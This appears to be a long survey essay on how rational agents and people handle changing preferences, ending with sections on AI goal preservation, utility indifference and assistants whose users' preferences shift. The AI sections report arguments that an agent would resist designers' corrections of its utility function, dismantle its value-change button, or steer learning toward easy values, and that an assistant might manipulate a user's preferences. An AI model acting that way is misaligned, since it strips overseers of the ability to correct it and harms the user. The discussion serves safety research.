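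Philosophers have mostly criticized the rule for beliefs. Bradley endorsed a general version of it in 2017, covering both the addition of a new possibility and the finer division of an old one. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it isn't a general requirement of rationality, and defend a more restricted principle. The problem arises when a new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose Ruth sees a neighbour digging by the marsh at night, and thinks he is four times as likely to oppose her project as to support it. A friend suggests that he may be building an otter den, which Ruth hadn't considered and which a supporter is much more likely to do. She should now be less suspicious of him, so she shouldn't keep the four-to-one ratio.

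A defender of the rule could apply it to narrower possibilities. The old ones might be "an opponent digging a drain", at 0.8, and "a supporter digging for some reason I had thought of", at 0.2. If the otter den gets 0.375, these fall to 0.5 and 0.125, so their ratio is still four to one. But the otter den also counts towards his being a supporter, so the total probability of that rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Whether the example breaks the rule therefore depends on which propositions count as the old possibilities.

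Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction will save Bradley's version, and that a theory also needs to account for people's dispositions towards propositions they aren't yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers her counterexamples by dividing the process into two stages, in which the agent first revises her list of possibilities and then extends her probabilities to it. This seems right, but much of the result then depends on the first stage, just as it depends on the map in de Blanc's method.

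Discovering a new consequence can also rule out old states, as in a later version of the theory by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020). This is closer to what happened to Ruth, who learned of the miller's dam and had to give up the idea of an original marsh. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slight doubts about her probabilities may not appear to follow reverse Bayesianism, because she may switch to a different set of probabilities when she becomes aware of something new. Schipper suggests that this may suit transformative experiences better.

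The source of a new idea can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a buyer whose supplier may reveal possibilities for strategic reasons. If Ruth first hears about beavers from a man who sells fences, she has reason to consider his motive before she assigns them any particular probability.

### Planning for what one hasn't thought of

People often know that their list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent assign a probability to discovering something she cannot yet imagine, and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), on agents who revise their models of cause and effect, uses a similar formula. The value of an act a is

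ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value of a on the agent's current beliefs),

where ξ(a) is the weight she gives to unknown outcomes and v* is the value she assigns to them. Suppose v* is −10 for Ruth. Planting willows has an expected value of 4 and a weight of 0.1, so it is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Rebuilding the dam has a higher expected value, 6, but she understands it less well and gives it a weight of 0.4, so it is worth −0.4. The formula captures a sensible kind of caution. But v* summarises her attitude to outcomes she cannot describe, so she has little to base it on.

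In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson disputes that awareness growth calls for a new theory. She defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it must rely on defective catch-all propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of". In her view, agents who become aware of something new refine possibilities they already had.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, also extend refinement from beliefs to values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. Dividing it looks like a plain compromise until they realise that he wants the seeds and she wants the rind. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. He thinks it equally likely that every way of dividing it is worth 5 to him, or that one way is worth 8 and another, equally likely, is worth 2. The average is 5 in both cases. But if he finds a difference,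 he can choose the better division, so he expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 if he thinks before choosing. Thinking is worthwhile if the effort lowers his utility by less than 1.5.

London and Mohseni prove that refining an agent's best option has a positive expected value, before costs, if she thinks the refined options might differ in value and if her present valuation equals the valuation she expects after refinement. The second condition resembles the predictable-drift test for learning about values. London and Mohseni relax strict reverse Bayesianism by letting the probability of the refined option change.

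Their theorem covers people who specify more precisely what they already endorse. It doesn't cover experiences that transform someone's preferences. If Ruth had always known the site's history, she could have split "restore the site" into "keep the marsh" and "bring back the meadow" and chosen the better one. But she valued restoration because she thought the marsh was original, so she has no reason to expect the values of the two refined options to average to the value she used to give restoration.

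## Choosing now when one's preferences will change

Dietrich and List's drinker acts against a preference he doesn't have yet by staying out of the bar. Ruth at twenty could do the same to her forty-year-old self, for instance by signing a contract that made it expensive to give up the cello. Both would be using present preferences to overrule later ones, though this seems wise in his case and harsh in hers.

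### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond, in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), studied the problem using the example of someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Suppose she rates trying it and then stopping at 5, never trying it at 0, and addiction at −20. But trying the drug would change her preferences, and she would then rate continuing at 8 and stopping at 2.

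A naive chooser considers only what she wants now. She tries the drug, planning to stop, and ends up addicted, an outcome she had rated at −20. A sophisticated chooser works backwards and sees that if she tried the drug, she would keep taking it, so trying it and then stopping is not available to her. She abstains because she rates abstaining at 0 and addiction at −20.

She might do better still by precommitting, which means restricting her later options or attaching a penalty to them. If a clinic could make sure that she stopped, at a loss to her of 2, she would get 5 − 2 = 3. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), whose analysis Hammond generalised, begins with Ulysses ordering his sailors to tie him tighter if he begs for release. According to *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, some drug users similarly check into rehabilitation centres,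 and some take disulfiram, which has unpleasant effects if they drink alcohol afterwards. An artificial agent able to rewrite its own goals might go further and prevent its preferences from changing.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another option, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops because she had resolved to, so she gets the full 5 without paying a clinic. One objection is that when the time comes to stop, she will prefer to carry on, by 8 to 2. McClennen answers that being resolute can serve her better at both times. If she couldn't rely on herself to stop, she would have abstained, and even with the craving she may prefer having tried the drug and stopped to never having tried it.

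This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but a weaker reason to keep the resolution, since by then she has already tried the drug. It is also odd to measure the benefit by a craving she would not have had if she had abstained. If she can stop and knows it, a sophisticated chooser would also try the drug, because she would predict that she'd stop. If she can't, her resolution is a naive plan. Resolve is also less attractive when a person would endorse the change in her preferences, as in Ruth's case, where being resolute might mean still practising scales at forty.

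### Impatience without new tastes

Strotz showed that people can reject their own plans even if what they enjoy stays the same. Suppose a man has £110,000 to spend over three years, and his utility from each year's spending is the logarithm of the amount. He gives the current year a weight of 1, the next year 1/2 and the year after that 1/3. His best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, which gives £60,000, £30,000 and £20,000. A year later he has £50,000 left, but the second year now has a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 1/2. He therefore divides the money two to one and spends about £33,300 instead of £30,000. His original plan was time-inconsistent because he departs from it without having learned anything new.

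If his weights had been 1, 1/2 and 1/4, he would have kept to his plan, because the second year would have counted twice as much as the third both before and after the first year passed. Strotz proves that the only weights that always have this property are those of the form λ(t) = kᵗ, where λ(t) is the weight of satisfaction t years away and k is a constant.

The problem arises because the weights depend on distance from the present. Someone who especially values drinking champagne on his birthday can give that date the same extra weight all year, so his preferences stay consistent. The function that gives Ruth points for the cello before thirty and for wetland work afterwards also ties its weights to fixed dates, so it is consistent over time, whatever its other faults.

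Even if this man foresees that he will divide whatever is left two to one, spending £60,000 in the first year is still his best choice. An economist who saw him spend £60,000, £33,300 and £16,700 could explain his spending with a single unchanging utility function that weights the three years at 1, 5/9 and 5/18. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers behave alike and an unchanging utility function represents their choices.

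Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting off a task. Ruth, however, could still abandon her plans even if she discounted the future at a constant rate, because what she enjoys changes too.

### A money pump over time

If a person's preferences reverse, a trader may be able to profit from it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. Suppose the preferred ticket is always worth £10 more to her than the other. In the morning, a friend offers her *In the Heights* for free or *Hamilton* for £5, and she pays the £5. In the afternoon, the friend offers to swap the tickets for another £5, and she pays again. She is now £10 poorer and has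 a ticket she could have had for free.

She loses money this way only if she doesn't foresee what will happen. If she knows in the morning that her preference will change and that her friend will offer the swap, she can see that buying *Hamilton* would leave her with *In the Heights* and £10 poorer, so she takes the free ticket and keeps it.

She might foresee her change of preference without being sure about the second offer. If she gives that offer a probability of p, buying *Hamilton* has an expected value, by her morning preferences, of

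(1 − p) × (10 − 5) + p × (−10) = 5 − 15p.

This is positive if p is below one third. If p is 20%, she expects to gain £2 by buying, so she should buy. If her friend then offers the swap, she loses £10, but she has lost a reasonable gamble and was not simply fooled.

Resolve also prevents the money pump. A resolute theatregoer buys *Hamilton* for £5 and turns down the swap, although by then she would prefer to accept it. A chooser who has foresight but not resolve can still overpay. Suppose the friend also sells a *Hamilton* ticket for £8 that nobody can exchange. A sophisticated chooser who expects that she would swap the £5 ticket will buy this one, since that morning *Hamilton* is worth £10 more to her than the free ticket. The resolute chooser sees the same show for £3 less. In both the morning and the afternoon, the sophisticated chooser would rather pay £5 for *Hamilton* than £8, so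 she spends the extra £3 only because she can't rely on herself to refuse the swap.

The impatient saver can be exploited too. Pettigrew proves that someone who discounts the future according to how far away it is, using the same rule every day, is safe from this kind of exploitation if and only if her discount rate is constant.

Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make it irrational to have changing values, because no unchanging preference would serve the theatregoer better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have escaped the pump. But she would also have picked *In the Heights* if her friend had offered her a single choice in the morning, and that show is worse by the preference she actually had then.

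Pettigrew contrasts this with someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. A bookmaker can exploit her too, but in her case other probabilities would do better on average across the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. That argument relies on a fixed utility function to measure how well the bets turn out, and a person whose values change doesn't have one.

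Pettigrew seems right that exploitability alone doesn't show irrationality. The theatregoer wasted £10 by the standards of both her morning and afternoon preferences, which gives her a reason to plan ahead. But the £10 is a cost to weigh against whatever she gains from changing, and someone who avoided such losses by never letting her values change would probably give up much more.

### A weighted sum of selves

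Planning ahead could mean giving one's other selves a say in the decision. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts so as to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. Pettigrew proposes a rule for this. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s),

where s ranges over the ways things might turn out, including how the person's values develop. Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each s add up to 1. The probabilities are the present self's alone, because her beliefs should already take account of any evidence about what she will believe later. Her present utilities need not take account of her later ones in the same way.

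Suppose that Ruth, at twenty, rates career A, playing in an orchestra, at 10 and career B, working as a wildlife warden, at 6. She expects that at forty she will rate them at 2 and 8, whichever she has chosen. If her present self has a weight of w and her later self has the rest, then

V(A) = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

V(B) = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w.

The orchestra scores higher only if w is above 0.6. If she thinks there is only an even chance that her values will change, her expected later ratings are 6 and 7, and the orchestra scores higher if w is above 0.2.

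The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs (2020) thinks Ruth should use only her present utilities, which amounts to giving them a weight w of 1. A defender can add that if Ruth cares about what she will want at forty, her present utilities already reflect that concern, so giving weight to her later self counts it twice. Pettigrew compares a person to a group. If one member decided for everybody using only her own utilities, the others would have a complaint. But a twenty-year-old who cares little about her later self violates no axiom, so the comparison shows at most that she is being unfair.

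### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters is how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are connected. Selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present self get more weight. A past self may also deserve some weight if the present self benefits from sacrifices the past self made.

Equal weights can favour giving in to oppression, even though they might look fairer. Suppose a woman under an oppressive government can either resist it or train herself to admire it. Her past, present and future selves would all rate resistance at 4. Her past and present selves rate admiration at 2, but her future self would rate it at 12. With equal weights, resistance scores 4 and admiration scores 16/3, or about 5.3. Pettigrew proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones. Resistance then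 scores higher if her admiring future self has a weight below 0.2.

The remedy gives the right answer in this case, but the more a person's values would change, the closer the rule comes to counting only her present values, and she most needs a rule when the change is large. Pettigrew places few strict limits on the weights, so reasonable people could put Ruth's w on either side of 0.6. Anyone choosing on her behalf would also have to decide the weights.

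The rule doesn't make Ruth consistent over time either. Suppose she always gives a weight of 0.7 to her present self and 0.3 to the other. At twenty, the orchestra scores 7.6 and the warden's job 6.6. At forty, the orchestra scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and the warden's job 7.4, so she would pay to switch. Pettigrew accepts this because he doesn't think being exploitable makes a person irrational.

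### Comparing one self with another

The threshold of 0.6 makes sense only if Ruth measures both selves' utilities on the same scale. Doubling her later ratings would not change her preferences, but it would raise the threshold to 0.75.

One way to put different selves' utilities on a common scale is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this because someone could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures. He suggests instead that people compare differences in utility. Ruth at forty might judge that she values orchestral life less than she used to, by as much as the difference she once saw between playing in a great hall and playing in a village church. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to put both selves' utilities on one scale.

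This requires less than an absolute measure of how much Ruth cares, but it is still demanding. By forty, she remembers her old love of the cello poorly, and at twenty, when she has to decide, she would have to guess what her later self would say. Pettigrew also requires her to describe the possible outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will care about, which she can't do if she has never thought of working on a wetland.

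### Selves that depend on the choice

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and taking a conservation job. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity and rate police work at 10. Conservation would leave her values unchanged, so its score stays at 5. If her present values get weight w and her later values get 1 − w, joining the police scores 3w + 10(1 − w), which is above 5 when w is below 5/7. The values she would have later can therefore outweigh her present preference for conservation, even though she will have them only if she joins.

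Pettigrew points out that her present preferences matter too, so she cannot conclude that she may join just because she would be glad to have joined. That inference also makes the wrong comparison, because his rule compares how each later self would rate the life that self actually gets.

Suppose a reader has no present preference between a novel about two friends and one about a large group. Reading the first would cheer her up, and she would then rate it at 8 and the second at 9. Reading the second would depress her, and she would then rate it at 3 and the first at 2. The rule compares the ratings each novel would get after she read it, 8 and 3, and so recommends the novel about two friends, even though she will end up preferring to have read the one about the group whichever she reads. Pettigrew acknowledges that this might look paradoxical. The recommendation is sensible if the numbers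 measure how satisfied she will be, but much less so if they measure what she wants to happen.

### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

So far, Ruth has been able to put numbers on what her later selves will want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is impossible for some choices, such as whether to have a first child. Paul thinks a person can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and becoming one may also change what she cares about most. She can't imagine the outcome well enough beforehand to give it a utility, so she can't calculate the expected utility of having a child. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like.

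Pettigrew replies that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her future utility as uncertain, like the weather. If 40% of parents who were once like her rate parenthood at 2 and 60% rate it at 4, its expected utility for her is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports is not authentic, because the person hasn't imagined living out the result. But this objection also applies to someone who chooses parenthood to discover what it is like, since she hasn't imagined it either.

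Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) also reply that the unknown experience may not matter enough to affect the decision. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wish for a child, 35% to money, which favours neither option, and 25% to what parenthood will feel like. Even if parenthood feels as bad as possible, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. Paul and two colleagues respond that people may give the experience a low weight just because they find it hard to evaluate. These replies weaken the claim that nobody can choose parenthood rationally, but they don't settle whether a person should use their present values or the ones they would have as a parent.

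Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) is about choices that change the chooser's preferences. She describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had become parents. He eventually had children, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His old and new preferences were each coherent, but he had no neutral set of preferences by which to compare them. She observes that people often avoid facing such decisions by drifting into them in small steps.

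The best reply is that people have preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and has no patience for jokes, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. This wish gives him a reason, by his present standards, to spend time with a friend who might change him. The reply doesn't help the man who dreaded becoming boring, unless he also wished he could stop minding. As Pettigrew notes, preferences about preferences can change too, which raises the same question about them.

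In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire a new value by working towards it for years while only partly understanding it, rather than by making one big decision. A student in a music appreciation class may keep herself listening with promises of chocolate, because she suspects that the music is worth more than she can yet hear in it. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic", because it anticipates a value she doesn't fully grasp. Ruth might have come to love the wetland in this way, by going on cold heron counts before she saw the point of them.

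A decision theorist could reply that the student now has an ordinary preference for becoming someone who loves music and is unsure whether she will succeed. That may explain why she signs up for the class. But it makes her aim sound like self-improvement, when she is trying to find out what is good about the music. It also treats her goal as fixed, although her idea of what she is trying to appreciate should improve as she listens.

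Callard's account fits Ruth's wetland better than a single calculation at twenty would, but it doesn't specify how many dull concerts the student should sit through before giving up. It also doesn't explain how Ruth lost her love of the cello, since she never aspired to lose it.

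## Whether an agent would protect its current utility function

An AI system that could edit its own program might be able to keep its values from ever changing, and several researchers have argued that it usually would. A person who loves the cello at twenty, by contrast, can't make sure that she will still love it at forty.

### The goal-preservation argument

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to keep its goals. A system considering a new goal hasn't adopted it yet, so it judges the change by the goal it already has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It would choose the goal that leads to more paperclips,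 which is nearly always its present one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, gives a similar example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, including keeping their final goals. If both claims are true, a machine with a bad goal would not drop it just by becoming more intelligent.

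The argument still allows an agent's derived preferences to change. An agent that wants to build bridges if a certain mathematical conjecture is true, and tunnels if it is false, will start building bridges if it proves the conjecture. At most, it might change its utility function by deleting the part about tunnels to save memory.

Whether an agent would protect its utility function also depends much on what its goal is about. If Ruth at twenty wants her life to contain as much cello playing as possible, she should refuse a pill that would replace her love of the cello with a love of wetlands. But she has no reason to refuse it if she wants to spend her evenings on whatever she loves at the time.

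### Three ways of judging a changed self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an ordinary action and its next utility function. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent weights the utility k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

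Suppose a chess-playing agent averages a utility of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and would average 0.1 if it played carelessly. With γ = 0.9, the value of continuing unchanged is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent then discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. It maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ), where hₖ is the history up to step k and uₖ₊₁ is the function it will have adopted by then. With γ = 0.9 and a utility of 1 at every step, it values the replacement at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so it makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy could do better by this agent's standard.

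An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself. It expects a utility of 6 whether or not it modifies itself, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent judges every future step by its current utility function and predicts that, if that function were replaced, its future self would act on the new one. That future self would have no reason to play well, so the agent values the replacement at only 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 and keeps its current function.

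Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so becoming a successor that would choose badly after any one of them would lower the agent's expected utility, and the agent won't do it. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covers agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Realistic agents don't need that condition, but it protects even an ignorant agent, which never expects a gain from modifying itself.

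Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly true by definition, because performance is judged by the same function these agents maximise. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. An agent designed to learn values by replacing one utility function with another would also want to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because its learning rule is part of a single utility function that never changes.

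### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

The theorem applies to agents that judge the future by their present goals, but a rational agent may not have to do so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer has the goal of painting it, so she isn't failing to pursue any of her goals.

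A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall when she decides not to press the button, and she must press it to get one. The paper argues in her defence that she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critic answers that it is irrational not to take the means to a goal you have, whether or not the failure comes later.

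The critic seems right about Marian, who wants the wall to be blue, not just to avoid failing at whatever she happens to want. Unlike Marian, an agent might count failures only against the goals it has at the time. Another commenter points out that if such an agent maximised its success by that standard, it would want to switch to very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan replies that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do, and accepts that they could have other reasons to keep their goals.

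An agent might also change its utility function by mistake. Dennis (2020) observes in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that the usual argument assumes a perfect predictive model, which would have to be as complex as reality. Without one, an agent could avoid every action it believed would change its function and still take one that did. This is a good reason to think that an agent's goals could change, but not to doubt that it would try to keep them.

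### When others will pay for a change

Even a perfectly realistic agent would change its utility function if the change led to a better outcome by its current function. Suppose a machine that values only paperclips would end up with 100 of them if it kept its function. If it came to value thumbtacks instead, it would still produce 20 paperclips as a by-product. If a thumbtack company offers it 90 paperclips to switch, switching yields 20 + 90 = 110 paperclips, so the machine switches. Any offer above 80 paperclips would be enough.

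The machine can't get 110 paperclips and keep its old function, because the company is paying for the change itself and won't pay unless it can tell that the change has happened. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such changes mainly where the agent would do better by its old function, the agent cares how others treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would probably keep its function.

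Omohundro recognised such exceptions. On Self-Aware Systems, he suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

Changing a utility function can also make a promise credible. Suppose a machine gains 10 utility if Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has cooperated, it has no reason to give her the reward, and Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate. If the machine visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking the promise, it will prefer to keep it, without needing McClennen's resolve. Alice then cooperates, and the machine gains 7 by its old utility function.

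Modifying a utility function can backfire in negotiations. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has given itself an enormous dislike of receiving less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both leave with nothing. In another example, a paperclip machine that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will produce them to hurt it and thereby serve its original goal.

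A series of changes can also defeat an agent's original goal even if the agent approves of each one. Suppose the paperclip machine could make 100 paperclips alone, but an alliance with a thumbtack machine would produce 120 of each. To build trust, both machines adopt a utility function that gives half weight to each product. Then a stronger machine that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave 40 of each, which is worth 40 on the shared function. Surrender would bring 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which is worth 150. The machines surrender, so the original paperclip machine now wants fewer paperclips.

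Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself when it first changes its utility function by adding a rule against any later change that its original function would reject. But its partners might not trust it if its old values could still influence later changes.

### Changing a function to keep a plan

An agent with time-inconsistent preferences has a similar problem with its later selves. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that discounts as Strotz's saver does, giving a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, because their discounted values are 10 and 8. On Tuesday, it prefers the reward of 16, because that reward is no longer discounted and the reward of 30 has a discounted value of 15.

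If the agent can edit its utility function, it can protect its present preferences by changing the weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the options are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

Miller and Yampolskiy think a rational agent could not be content to let its later self choose differently, because if it preferred its later preferences, it would already have them. This does not seem to follow. Ruth might want to let herself choose her career at forty without already sharing the tastes she will have then. In practice, the agent's creators may have prevented it from editing its utility function, or it may have an easier way to bind its later self. If it travelled near the speed of light, it would also have to decide which clock to use to measure m.

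### Designs that permit change

Designers who expect to make mistakes may want an agent that lets them replace its utility function. Arbital's *Preference framework* defines a preference framework as a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers and may update or otherwise change those preferences. One example switches between two utility functions when someone presses a button. The resulting preferences need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

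The button example comes from utility indifference, a method that Armstrong first proposed for shutting AI systems down and later adapted to changes of values. Suppose an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt another function, v. To remove any incentive to block the signal or to bring it about, the designers add a compensating term. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

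v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Here u → v means that the signal gets through, and u → u means that a random process blocks it for good, which is extremely unlikely. E stands for an expected value.

Suppose the agent makes cello bows and expects a utility of 100 if it continues, but 30 if it is changed to count herons. The compensating term is 100 − 30 = 70, so the agent expects 30 + 70 = 100 after the change, the same as if it had kept making bows. Because the 70 is a constant, it doesn't affect how the agent then counts herons. This compensation only cancels the loss, whereas the thumbtack company's payment made switching profitable.

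Armstrong proves that the agent will pursue u alone until the change and v alone afterwards. One problem is that the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, which Armstrong notes is required for indifference. Suppose the bow maker could get wood for one more bow by pulling down the hide it will later need for watching herons. This would raise its expected u to 101 and lower its expected v to 0. The compensating term would rise to 101, so the agent would expect 101 in total and pull down the hide.

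An indifferent agent also has no reason to look after the mechanism that changes its values. It might take the button apart if it needed raw materials, or build other agents that lack one. Designers could add a preference for learning new values, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent. The method also doesn't specify which v to choose.

### Learners that steer their own learning

Armstrong shows that whether an agent unsure of its values needs compensation depends on how it evaluates the future, even though it may seem to have reason enough to find out what its values are. In his example, an agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

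Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce one cake or three deaths. By its present values, these are worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Under Dewey's rule, the agent judges each future by the values it would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

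But an agent that follows Dewey's rule may be able to predict the answer. If it knows that it will hear "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, so it would ask. Either way, it is biased towards learning whichever values are easier to satisfy.

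This agent fails the predictable-drift test because it expects its confidence in cake to rise from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong proposes a rule, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This rule is not enough when the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, but expects to be told that the harder option is right. Each option keeps an expected probability of 0.5, but asking which is right lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1.

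Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every further fact. If the agent would be told, on asking, that deaths are wrong whenever they are easy, then learning that they are easy must convince it that they are wrong, whether or not it asks. This removes the incentive to avoid asking, but Armstrong doesn't know how to design such an agent and thinks the condition may be too strong.

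### Whether a learned system needs a fixed goal

All these designs assume that something at the top stays fixed, either a utility function or a rule for changing one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in 2022 that nothing requires a learned system to have this structure. He calls a system a "wrapper-mind" if a fixed goal directs all its abilities but those abilities never revise the goal. People don't seem to work this way. They can think about their deepest aims with the same faculties they use for everything else, and sometimes they change those aims as a result. If a trained AI system were similar, it might have no single utility function to protect.

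One reply is that reflection could produce a fixed goal even if training didn't. A system with conflicting aims might decide what it wanted most and start acting on that. Hunger strikers show that an aim reached by reasoning can override a very basic drive. If an AI system reached such an aim and judged its future by it, the system would have the same reason to protect that aim as the realistic agent has to protect its own.

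Reflection could plausibly lead an agent to a fixed goal, but it could also have other results. Hunger strikers still feel hungry after they decide not to eat, and most people who think hard about their values still have several afterwards. Some decide to stay open to changing their minds. Researchers can measure how stable the values of current models are, but a model whose values stay the same under questioning may not have a fixed goal that it would act to protect. If a system did settle on a fixed goal through reflection, the goal it then protected might not be the one its designers had trained it to pursue.

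## Assisting a person whose preferences change

An AI assistant with the fixed goal of satisfying a person still has to deal with changes in that person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. The assistant may also have helped change her mind, since a system trained to maximise her satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well.

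### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Researchers often model an assistant's choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- S, a set of states the world can be in
- A, a set of actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that transition

The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over a horizon of H steps. The reward function R stays the same throughout, so the model cannot represent Alice's change of mind.

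Carroll and colleagues add a fifth part, Θ, the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. They call the resulting model a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP.

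A single event can now have a different reward for each θ, and the model doesn't specify which one to use. This is harmless if some policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous. The designers then have to choose a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. Once they choose U, the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

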